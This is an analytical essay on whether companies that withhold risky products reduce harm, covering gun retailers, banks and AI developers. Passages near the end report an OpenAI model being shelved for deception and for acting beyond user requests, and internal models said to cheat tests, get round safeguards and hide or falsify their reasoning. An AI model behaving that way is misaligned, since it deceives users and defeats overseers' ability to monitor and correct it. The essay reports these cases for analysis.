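Dick's, a large American sporting goods chain, stopped selling assault-style rifles in most of its shops after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. These rifles, such as the AR-15, are semi-automatic and modelled on military weapons. The following year the company opened a chain of hunting and fishing shops, Field & Stream, which sold similar rifles. The first withdrawal therefore moved some of the sales to another part of the same business, much as Juul later kept many of its mango customers by selling them mint.

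On 14 February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Two weeks later Dick's stopped selling assault-style rifles at all 35 Field & Stream shops as well. It also stopped selling high-capacity magazines and raised its minimum age for gun buyers to 21 (Jenkins, 2018, *Dick's Sporting Goods Won't Sell Assault-Style Rifles*). Federal law already set that age for handguns bought from licensed dealers, but it let those dealers sell rifles and shotguns to 18-year-olds. Dick's destroyed about $5 million worth of its remaining assault-style rifles rather than return them to the manufacturers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). That at least kept those particular guns from going to a rival shop.

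Customers boycotted Dick's and more than 60 employees quit, the Indianapolis Business Journal reports. Two suppliers, the gun makers Springfield and Mossberg, retaliated by ending their business with the chain, according to the trade site GunsAmerica.

Dick's own estimates of what this cost vary widely. GunsAmerica reported a loss of $150 million in sales, while Fortune (2019) put the 2018 loss at about $300 million, as customers moved to Cabela's, Bass Pro Shops and local dealers. That is roughly 2–4% of the company's annual revenue. Outsiders can't easily check either figure, because both depend on what Dick's would otherwise have sold. The gun market was weak at the time, so its hunting business might have shrunk anyway. The figures also include lost sales of tents and boots, and losing those did nothing to reduce harm.

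The main independent figure, by contrast, is a 3.7% increase in the number of people visiting Dick's on the weekend after the announcement. It comes from Reveal Mobile, a firm that analyses phone location data, and was reported by Retail Dive. But it covers a single weekend, when the chain was getting heavy news coverage, and it counts visits rather than purchases. One purchase by a supporter could not make up for losing a hunter who had spent money there every autumn. The chief executive, Ed Stack, told Fortune, "The ones that are mad at us, we've lost them."

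Sales at Dick's recovered, rising 3.2% at established shops in the second quarter of 2019, the best result since 2016. The share price, a little above $30 when Stack made his announcement, passed $200 in 2024. Neither figure isolates the effect of the gun policy, and the pandemic's boom in outdoor sports accounts for much of the later growth, but they show that Dick's survived the boycott comfortably. Dick's could make up for lost gun sales by selling more of other products, such as trainers, whereas Smith & Wesson made most of its money from handguns.

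In 2019 Dick's removed guns and some hunting gear from 125 of its more than 720 main shops, after a test in ten of them, according to Retail TouchPoints' *DICK’S Sporting Goods Will Halt Gun Sales At 125 Stores*. This looks less like restraint than the 2018 decision did. Guns earn slimmer margins than most of what Dick's sells, and since the company tested the change first, it was probably considering profits as well as principles.

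### Walmart's own forecast

In 1994 Walmart stopped selling handguns everywhere except Alaska. In 2015 it dropped assault-style rifles, which fewer than a third of its shops stocked, and said weak demand was the only reason (24/7 Wall St., *Dick's Sporting Goods to Halt Sales of All Assault-Style Rifles*, 2018). If that was true, the 2015 decision doesn't count as restraint. In February 2018 Walmart raised its minimum age for gun buyers to 21.

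Walmart's largest step followed two shootings in its shops in the summer of 2019. A man killed two employees in Southaven, Mississippi, and days later another killed more than 20 people in El Paso, Texas. Walmart then announced that it would stop selling handguns in Alaska. It also said it would stop selling handgun ammunition and some ammunition used in military-style rifles once existing stocks ran out.

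Walmart's chief executive, Doug McMillon, expected the company's share of American ammunition sales to fall from around 20% to between 6% and 9%, according to a memo that Fortune (2019) describes. The forecast indicates how much Walmart's own sales would fall, but hardly anything about how much total sales would fall. Suppose Americans had been buying 100 million boxes a year, 20 million of them at Walmart. If rivals replaced every box Walmart stopped selling, total sales would stay the same, and a share of 6–9% would mean that Walmart still sold 6–9 million boxes. If rivals replaced none, total sales would shrink, and the same share would mean about 5–8 million. In either case, Walmart would sell between 11 and 15 million fewer boxes.

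Rivals probably replaced most of the sales Walmart gave up. One box of 9mm cartridges is much like another, and a gun owner who can't find any at Walmart can order them online. But customers may have bought fewer cartridges if they had to pay more elsewhere, or if they used to add a box to their weekly shop. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

Walmart faced less anger than Dick's had. McMillon told CNBC that customers had given "a little bit" of blowback, "but not much", according to GunsAmerica's *Walmart CEO on Blowback from Customers after Halting Ammo Sales* (2019). He had reason to understate the blowback, but Walmart was also harder to boycott because many of its customers went there for groceries and it still sold hunting rifles and shotguns.

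### Who followed and who kept selling

Walmart raised its age limit for gun purchases on the same day as Dick's, according to Michigan Public's *Walmart Joins Dick's Sporting Goods In Tighter Limits On Gun Sales* (2018). Dick's probably influenced at least the timing. The Parkland shooting could have prompted both companies independently, but it had happened two weeks earlier, so it doesn't explain why Walmart acted within hours of Dick's. Other retailers acted within days.

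| Company | Response in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Walmart | Raised its minimum age to 21 |
| L.L. Bean | Raised its minimum age to 21 |
| Kroger | Raised the age to 21 at its Fred Meyer shops, then decided to stop selling guns there |
| REI | Stopped ordering from Vista Outdoor, a supplier that also owned a rifle maker |
| Bass Pro Shops and Cabela's | Kept selling assault-style rifles |
| Independent dealers | Mostly kept selling |

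This is much better evidence that restraint can spread than anything that happened after CVS stopped selling cigarettes. But guns were at most a sideline for the companies that followed Dick's. Walmart sold only about 2% of America's firearms, and REI sold none. Page Society's *Revising the Playbook* (2023), a teaching case on Dick's, lists Cabela's, Bass Pro Shops, Sportsman's Warehouse and local businesses as its main competitors in guns. Restraint by these sellers would have mattered most, and they could expect to gain the customers Dick's turned away.

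REI's decision led Vista Outdoor, which made bicycle helmets and water bottles as well as ammunition, to sell its rifle maker, Savage Arms, to a group led by Savage's own managers in 2019. Savage kept making rifles under its new owners, just as the plants that Duchin and colleagues studied kept polluting after they were sold.

Asking customers not to carry guns openly loses a shop almost nothing, and this form of restraint spread more easily. Walmart made the request in its shops in September 2019, even where state law allowed open carry. Kroger made the same request that week in similar language, Retail Dive reports, and CVS and Walgreens soon did too.

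### Whether fewer people were harmed

No study isolates the effect of Dick's exit in 2018 or of Walmart's changes in 2018 and 2019 on gun sales or deaths. *The Walmart Effect* (2020) examines Walmart's 1994 decision to stop selling handguns, using difference-in-differences to compare counties with and without a Walmart. It estimates that the decision reduced suicides in the affected counties by 3.3–7.5% through 2005, or roughly 5,000 to 12,000 deaths. Homicides did not change.

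It makes sense that suicides would fall and homicides wouldn't. Someone in a suicidal crisis may act on impulse, and the crisis can pass before he gets to another shop. A person who wants a gun for crime has more time to look for one and can often get it illegally.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. Guns account for a little over half of American suicides, so if the exit prevented only gun suicides, those must have fallen by about 6–13% in the affected counties. That is a lot for one retailer to achieve when other shops still sold handguns and millions of people already owned one. The Brady Act, a federal law that introduced a five-day wait for handguns in many states in February 1994, may explain some of the effect. It also applied in counties without a Walmart, but if it saved more lives in the kinds of places where Walmart had shops, the estimate for Walmart would include some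 of the law's effect. The exit may well have saved lives, though probably fewer than the study's upper estimate.

*The role of firearm and alcohol availability in firearm suicide* offers weaker support. It compares Californians who injured or killed themselves with guns to other residents. The risk would be 17% higher if every community had high rather than low gun sales, which corresponds to about 257 extra injuries a year. When the researchers left rifles and shotguns out of the sales data, the associations shrank by about half. This suggests that limits on those guns, such as Dick's higher age limit, might affect suicide too. But people at greater risk may live where more people want guns, so the study can't show that injuries would fall if a store stopped selling them.

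Dick's withdrawal of assault-style rifles probably prevented few deaths. VICE News cites an industry estimate that only about 12% of these rifles came from large retailers, and Dick's sold only some of those. Rifles of all kinds are involved in a small share of American gun murders. Assault-style rifles matter more in mass shootings, but mass shootings are so rare that if one chain's exit prevented one, no study could detect it.

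National background checks, which licensed dealers have to run before most sales, are a poor guide, though people on both sides sometimes cite them instead. One check can cover several guns, and some states also run checks for permits without a sale. The totals also swing with politics, because many people buy guns when they expect new restrictions. After Donald Trump's victory in 2016 removed that fear, American gun production fell by 29% in a year, from 10.7 million to 7.6 million, according to the trade magazine Shooting Industry. If Walmart had stopped selling guns and half its customers had bought none elsewhere, national sales would have dropped by 1%, which is too little to detect in the totals.

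A comparison between areas, like the ones researchers made for CVS, would need local sales records, which most states don't publish.

### When banks joined in

Two large banks also acted after Parkland. In March 2018 Citigroup announced that retailers who wanted its services would have to refuse gun buyers who had not passed a background check, restrict sales to people under 21, and stop selling high-capacity magazines. The next month Bank of America said it would stop lending to companies that made military-style guns for civilians.

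A bank can bind many shops with one condition in its contracts. But a retailer who disliked Citigroup's terms could go to another bank, so the policy could bind only firms that found it hard or expensive to switch. Many of Citigroup's retail clients may already have met the conditions or sold no guns.

The states were much larger customers of the banks than the gun companies were. In 2021 Texas barred its public bodies from signing large contracts with companies that discriminate against the firearms industry, and passed a similar law to protect oil and gas companies. These laws threatened the banks' underwriting business, in which they buy bonds from cities and school districts and resell them to investors. Texas used its power as a customer to punish restraint, as the US government later did in its dispute with Anthropic.

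Five of the largest underwriters left the Texas market. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2022) compared borrowers that had relied heavily on those banks with borrowers that had not. Interest costs rose for the borrowers that had relied on them heavily, and fewer banks competed for the bonds those borrowers sold by auction. The paper estimated that Texas's public bodies would pay an extra $303–532 million in interest on the $32 billion they borrowed in the first eight months, or about 1–1.7% of the amount borrowed.

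The estimate covers both laws, so it can't show how much the law protecting gun companies cost on its own. Still, it suggests that Texas was willing to make its own taxpayers pay hundreds of millions of dollars to retaliate against the banks. A firm that considers only how many customers it might lose will underestimate the risk of retaliation.

Citigroup first told Texas that its firearms policy did not discriminate, and went back to underwriting bonds there. In January 2023 the state's attorney general decided that the policy did discriminate and shut the bank out of most of this business. At the end of that year Citigroup announced that it would leave the municipal bond market. So Texas had already lost much of its leverage over the bank by the time Citigroup dropped the policy in June 2025.

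Federal pressure is a more likely reason for the reversal. President Trump had been accusing banks of turning conservatives away since he returned to office in January, and Citigroup acknowledged concerns about fair access to banking when it changed course. In August, two months after Citigroup's decision, he signed a "fair banking" order directing regulators to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The order can't have caused the reversal, but Citigroup could already see where federal policy was heading. The order also makes it riskier for any other bank to try a policy like the one Citigroup dropped.

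### Whether the retailers changed the law

Both big retailers wanted rules that would bind their competitors. Stack told Fortune that assault-style rifles "should be banned", and Dick's lobbied Congress. Walmart (2019) was more cautious. It called for stronger background checks, but said only that Congress should debate whether to bring back the federal ban on assault weapons, which had expired in 2004.

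Several states, including Florida, Vermont, California and Washington, raised the minimum age for buying some or all long guns to 21 in 2018, but they would almost certainly have done so without Dick's example. Florida's governor, Rick Scott, proposed the change on 23 February, five days before Dick's announced its own. He signed it into law on 9 March, while survivors of the school shooting in his state were campaigning for it. Vermont's governor changed his mind about gun laws after police stopped a planned school shooting there.

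The retailers may have helped a little to raise the minimum purchase age in California, which acted in September, and in Washington, where voters approved a higher age for semi-automatic rifles in November. The retailers had little reason to oppose a rule they already followed. But both states already had strong gun-control movements, and no study compares places where the retailers had more influence with places where they had less.

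State law could also hinder restraint. In March 2018, a 20-year-old in Oregon sued Dick's and Walmart after they refused to sell him a rifle or ammunition, arguing that the state's law against age discrimination gave him the right to buy. A careful shop therefore has one more reason to want a higher legal minimum age, which removes the risk of such lawsuits.

In June 2022, Congress required extra background checks on gun buyers under 21 but did not raise the minimum purchase age. A month earlier, an 18-year-old had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. He had legally bought two assault-style rifles through a local dealer soon after his birthday, though neither Dick's nor Walmart would have sold them to him.

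## AI products withheld or restricted

When an AI developer refuses a customer or holds back a model, other suppliers are usually free to step in, as the gun dealer in Uvalde was. They have done so anywhere from immediately to several months later.

### Facial recognition for the police

In one week of June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft refused to supply American police with facial recognition, which compares a face in a photo with a database of known faces. A Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd two weeks earlier, and protesters were demanding limits on police power. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition altogether. Amazon barred the police from its tool, Rekognition, for a year, and in 2021 extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police departments until a federal law governed it.

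None of the three gave up much business. IBM was a minor supplier, Microsoft said it had no police departments as customers, and Amazon had only a few publicly known ones. Specialist companies such as NEC and Idemia already supplied most of the market, so police forces could keep buying the technology without interruption.

Clearview AI, the best-known alternative, had copied about 3 billion photos from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. In January 2020 it claimed more than 600 law enforcement agencies as users. In March 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that it had 30 billion photos and had run nearly a million searches for American police.

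A police force using Rekognition typically searched its own collection of booking photos, so someone who had never been arrested was unlikely to appear in the results. With Clearview, anyone whose picture is online can be a false match. Clearview was therefore a substitute with weaker safeguards, but it was growing quickly before the three companies acted and would probably have kept growing if they had stayed in the market.

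Several cities and states then restricted facial recognition by law. Boston banned its city agencies from using it later that month, Portland, Oregon, did so in September, and Vermont stopped its police from using it in October. Maine followed in 2021. It is hard to give the companies much credit for these laws, because San Francisco had passed its ban in 2019 and the protests that influenced the companies also influenced legislators. Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's permission in 2021, then loosened the rule a year later. Microsoft was waiting for a federal law, but the bills that members of Congress introduced in the summer of 2020 never passed the Senate.

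A 2008 Illinois privacy law led to a stronger limit on Clearview. To settle a lawsuit under that law, the company agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private businesses in the country, and to stop selling to the Illinois police for five years.

### Restricted image generators

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into a picture, and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. The company had removed explicit images from the training data, and it blocked requests for sexual pictures and realistic faces of real people. Google presented a similar generator, Imagen, in May but didn't release it, citing the risk of misuse.

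On 22 August the London start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion and published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a good gaming computer could run the image generator at home. The licence forbade harmful uses and the software included a nudity filter, but users could switch the filter off by changing a little code, and nobody could see what they did next. OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2 about four and a half months before Stable Diffusion's release, and dropped its waiting list five weeks after it. OpenAI credited better safety systems, though competition must also have put pressure on it to stop waiting.

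Stability AI then tried restraint itself by filtering nudity out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. Many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5, which they already had on their computers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people who have downloaded them can keep using that version, even if the developer restricts later ones.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making fake pictures of particular people, 96% of them women. Most were modified versions of Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open model. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Downloads are a loose guide to harm, because one person may make thousands of pictures with a model and another may never use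 it. The count also leaves out finished products, such as the nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores.

Many of these models were on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. Within two months 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face, a larger site where developers share AI models.

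OpenAI's limits kept DALL-E 2 from being used for most of this abuse. But the people the limits turned away had the strongest reason to switch to another model, and they could do so once a single developer published its model's weights.

### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The careful firm, Anthropic, lost far more in its dispute with the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The military came to rely particularly on Anthropic's Claude, for example to analyse intelligence in Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir.

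Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a court's account, reports that Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th.

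The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so it could agree to that use once the models improve. It also opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, which better models would make worse.

President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even though the government could have bought from another company. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and ordered its products removed from military systems within 180 days.

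### Who took the work

ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action. The terms were closer to Anthropic's than one would expect from such a quick deal. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or military policy already required human control. OpenAI would also run the models on its own cloud systems, apply its own safeguards and involve cleared staff.

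On paper, OpenAI's agreement was weaker than what Anthropic had asked for, because a promise to follow existing rules adds little to them. OpenAI argued that its technical controls made the agreement stronger in practice, but outsiders can't test that on a classified network. The Intercept, which obtained the contracts Biddle describes, reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse requests.

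After heavy public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause to their contract within days, barring intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the original deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. The clause is the best sign that Anthropic's refusal affected more than its own sales, because without the public dispute, few people would have asked what OpenAI's contract allowed.

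Replacing the software took much longer than signing the contract. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Maven had switched months earlier. By early October, about seven months after the order, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

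Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had led the Pentagon's side of the argument, so he had a reason not to say that the replacements were worse. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems. But he said this was because those systems lacked agents and other connections, so his complaint doesn't show that the military lost a better model.

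Michael also called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, and the Pentagon now wants several, which makes the next refusal less effective. The military took seven months to work around Anthropic's refusal because so many systems depended on Claude. If a supplier refuses in 2027 and two other suppliers' models already run on the same classified network, the military may need only days to switch.

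The diversion ratio for the Pentagon's business was probably close to 1, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic's refusal reduced harm. The Pentagon said at the time that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the refusal prevented no harm directly, and Anthropic lost a great deal of ordinary work over uses the Pentagon had not planned. If the Pentagon does want those uses, it now has suppliers whose contracts restrict it less. In either case, Anthropic no longer has a say in how the military uses AI, although it had refused only two uses.

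### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The contract's $200 million ceiling was only about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $14 billion in February. The blacklisting mattered more because it drove away other customers. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars of business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company made this claim while seeking relief in court, and the figure depends on sales that never happened.

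Anthropic gained other customers after the refusal. Claude became the top free app in Apple's American App Store the day after the deadline passed, and by April Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion. Most of that growth probably came from businesses that wanted Claude to write software. Revenue was already rising steeply before the dispute, so nobody can say how much the refusal added. Anthropic may have gained consumers but lost contractors, and ended up with less revenue than it would have had otherwise.

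Anthropic's customer could tell other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, which is closer to what Texas did to the banks than to the Dick's boycott, where customers could only shop elsewhere.

### What the courts have decided

Two courts have disagreed about whether the government broke the law. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model. She struck down Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the two risk labels. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that her order leaves the military free to choose another supplier. The order bars it from punishing Anthropic in dealings unrelated to the disputed contract.

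On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, and it rejected the retaliation claim. Claude therefore remains excluded from the Pentagon's own systems, including those that contractors run for it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

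If the label stands, developers considering whether to refuse a government contract, including those that have never sold to the military, will have to weigh the possible loss of other business as well as the contract. Anthropic's example may deter them, as Smith & Wesson's may have deterred other gun makers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers could use a similar model. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

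The firm refused some customers but stayed in the market. Withholding the model from everyone would have denied it to defenders too and left them no better prepared for the next model of its kind.

Within weeks of Anthropic limiting Mythos Preview to a list of approved organisations, OpenAI had a model that did about as well on one test of hacking ability. The test, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a simulated attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. By the end of April the institute had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better at the test. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its ordinary paying customers, with filters against misuse. Filters are a weaker safeguard than Anthropic's list, because an attacker who can use a model can try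 to trick its filters, while one who isn't on the list can't log in.

OpenAI did not need to copy Anthropic's model to catch up, because it was already training its own. Anthropic's restraint could therefore give defenders only as much time as its lead over OpenAI, which was less than a month. That is little time, because although a programmer may fix a flaw in a day, a hospital or a power company can take months to install the fix. Early access still helped wherever a partner fixed a flaw in time.

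Mythos Preview may have had more influence on the argument for regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses it as his main evidence that disclosure rules are no longer enough. He wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He would then let the government block any that fail. He adds that other developers have since accepted positions Anthropic already held. But his evidence is what the model can do, which an ordinary release would also have shown the public, probably with more harm.

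### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers lost only an upgrade, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since earlier that month. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the new version was expected to be much better at working without human help. A model that exceeds its instructions can also do the most damage when it works that way.

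OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model. Businesses do not want to give an AI agent access to their email and accounts if it lies about what it does there, so OpenAI might have made the same decision even if it cared only about its reputation. It still gave up sales to rivals for a time.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap lasted one or two months. Whether the wait reduced harm depends on how much better the successor behaves. The release implies OpenAI judged that the new model met the standard the old one had missed, but OpenAI sets that standard and had a strong reason to want a model on sale.

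### How quickly others filled the gap

| What the firm held back | Replacement | Time to replacement | Safeguards of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition for US police | Clearview AI, NEC and others | None, as they were already selling | Weaker at Clearview |
| Image generators without strict limits | Stable Diffusion | About 4.5 months | Much weaker, and easy to remove |
| Claude for two military uses | OpenAI and xAI | Hours for a contract, seven months for the full switch | Weaker contract terms at OpenAI |
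| Mythos Preview for the public | GPT-5.5 | Less than a month | Filters instead of a list of approved users |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, from the same firm | One or two months | Stricter, by OpenAI's own account |

No case shows a lasting gap in what customers could get. Four show a delay, and the police didn't have to wait. The delays differ in value. Stable Diffusion permanently ended one of them, because its weights are still in circulation, while OpenAI chose when to end the wait for a new Astra.

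Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon seems to be the only case in which holding back might have helped the careful firm commercially, and the evidence is an app ranking and revenue that was already rising. Clearview gained customers in the years after 2020, but in that case it was the rival, not the careful firm.

These cases may make restraint look less effective than it is. If every developer quietly declined to build a product, it would stay off the market, but it would not appear in the table because there would be no news coverage of it.

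### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can withhold a model from sale and still use it internally. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described employees who doubted that these models could ever be released safely. One proposal was to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies.

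This would stop criminals from buying access, but some of the dangers don't involve a customer. Mills writes that unreleased models have already caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a capable model may learn to cheat or get round a safeguard if that earns a higher score. Researchers used to catch this behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but Mills' sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

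Thieves might also steal an unreleased model's weights, and staff might use the model to design its successor before they understand its faults. The exit formula omits these risks because it includes only harm from sales.

Withholding a model from customers can increase its internal use, since the computers that would have served customers are free for other work. Suppose a model would do 100 units of harm a year through its customers and 40 inside the company. If the company withholds it, rivals' products do 70 units of harm to the same customers. Total harm falls from 140 to 110 if internal use stays the same. But if the company uses the spare computers to double its internal use, and internal harm doubles too, total harm rises to 150.

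The case for keeping models internal is that a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers, and can switch the model off if something goes wrong. This supervision helps only if people can tell what the model is doing. The company could also let outsiders use the results in fields such as mathematics and science. An Anthropic mathematician has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he produced with an unreleased version of Claude.

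Mills' sources were anonymous, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But the companies' replies didn't dispute the main point. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. In September Jain had gone further, saying that development must be safe inside the company as well as when a model reaches users. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility began in training.

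A law can leave the same gap. Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model's "deployment", and if that means only its release to customers, a developer whose model failed the tests could still use it internally. Some of the employees Mills describes want the companies to stop training new models, which would deal with the internal risk, but a firm would have to give up much more than it does by cancelling a launch. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had taken a smaller step of that kind when it delayed training a recent model to improve its security.

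## Promises by AI developers to slow down, and their conditions

A developer that delays training as well as launch also reduces the danger inside the company, but gives its rivals more time. A developer that promises such a delay in advance has to decide whether the promise still holds if rivals carry on. Anthropic first promised to pause, with an exception if rivals were acting recklessly. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to delay only in certain situations, which depend on what its rivals are doing.

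### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which paired levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before that level's safeguards were ready. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

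Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, of October 2024, also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. GovAI concludes that all the commitments were conditional in principle, but many people had understood the pause as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

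The policy also gave Anthropic a reason to overlook danger. If the company declared that a model had reached a threshold, it might have to pause or add very expensive safeguards, so it was better off if its tests found that the model fell just short.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the language about pausing. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

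The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely on security. An AI model that could help experts create new biological weapons would be worth stealing, and Anthropic thinks developers of such models would probably need roughly RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop even governments from taking a model's weights. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to this level of security for future models. It now only recommends it to the industry, and plans to extend its own existing ASL-3 protections to more uses.

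Anthropic also raised the threshold for AI that does AI research. Previously, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make the case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A model now reaches the threshold if it could produce two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic no longer promises to make that case even for a model that reaches the new threshold.

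In return, outsiders get more information. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers unreleased models if they pose significant extra risks, and a public list of safety goals that are not "hard commitments". Anthropic can still decide to go ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, but it must then use the report to compare the rivals' safeguards with its own and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the board, must then approve the report.

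### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 lists three situations in which Anthropic's obligations depend on its competitors. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold of two years' progress in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
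| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table omits the most likely situation, in which one careless rival is three months behind Anthropic. Anthropic would then have no clear lead and its competitors would not all be safe, so the appendix would not require a delay. According to ABC News, Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

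The second situation also becomes less likely with every additional competitor. If five rivals each have an independent 80% chance of being able to show that they have contained the risk, the chance that all five can is only about 33%.

OpenAI's safeguards are conditional in the opposite direction. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent policy, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

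The direction of the condition matters when companies don't know exactly what their rivals are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it has evidence that a rival is careless. Anthropic's old exception worked the same way, but under version 3.0 the company adopts its strongest safeguards only once it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Outsiders can also see OpenAI's trigger more easily, because it depends on a public release rather than a lead over unreleased models. But one careless rival is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, and in the example with five rivals, the chance that at least one is careless is 67%.

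### Whether Anthropic was right to drop the promise

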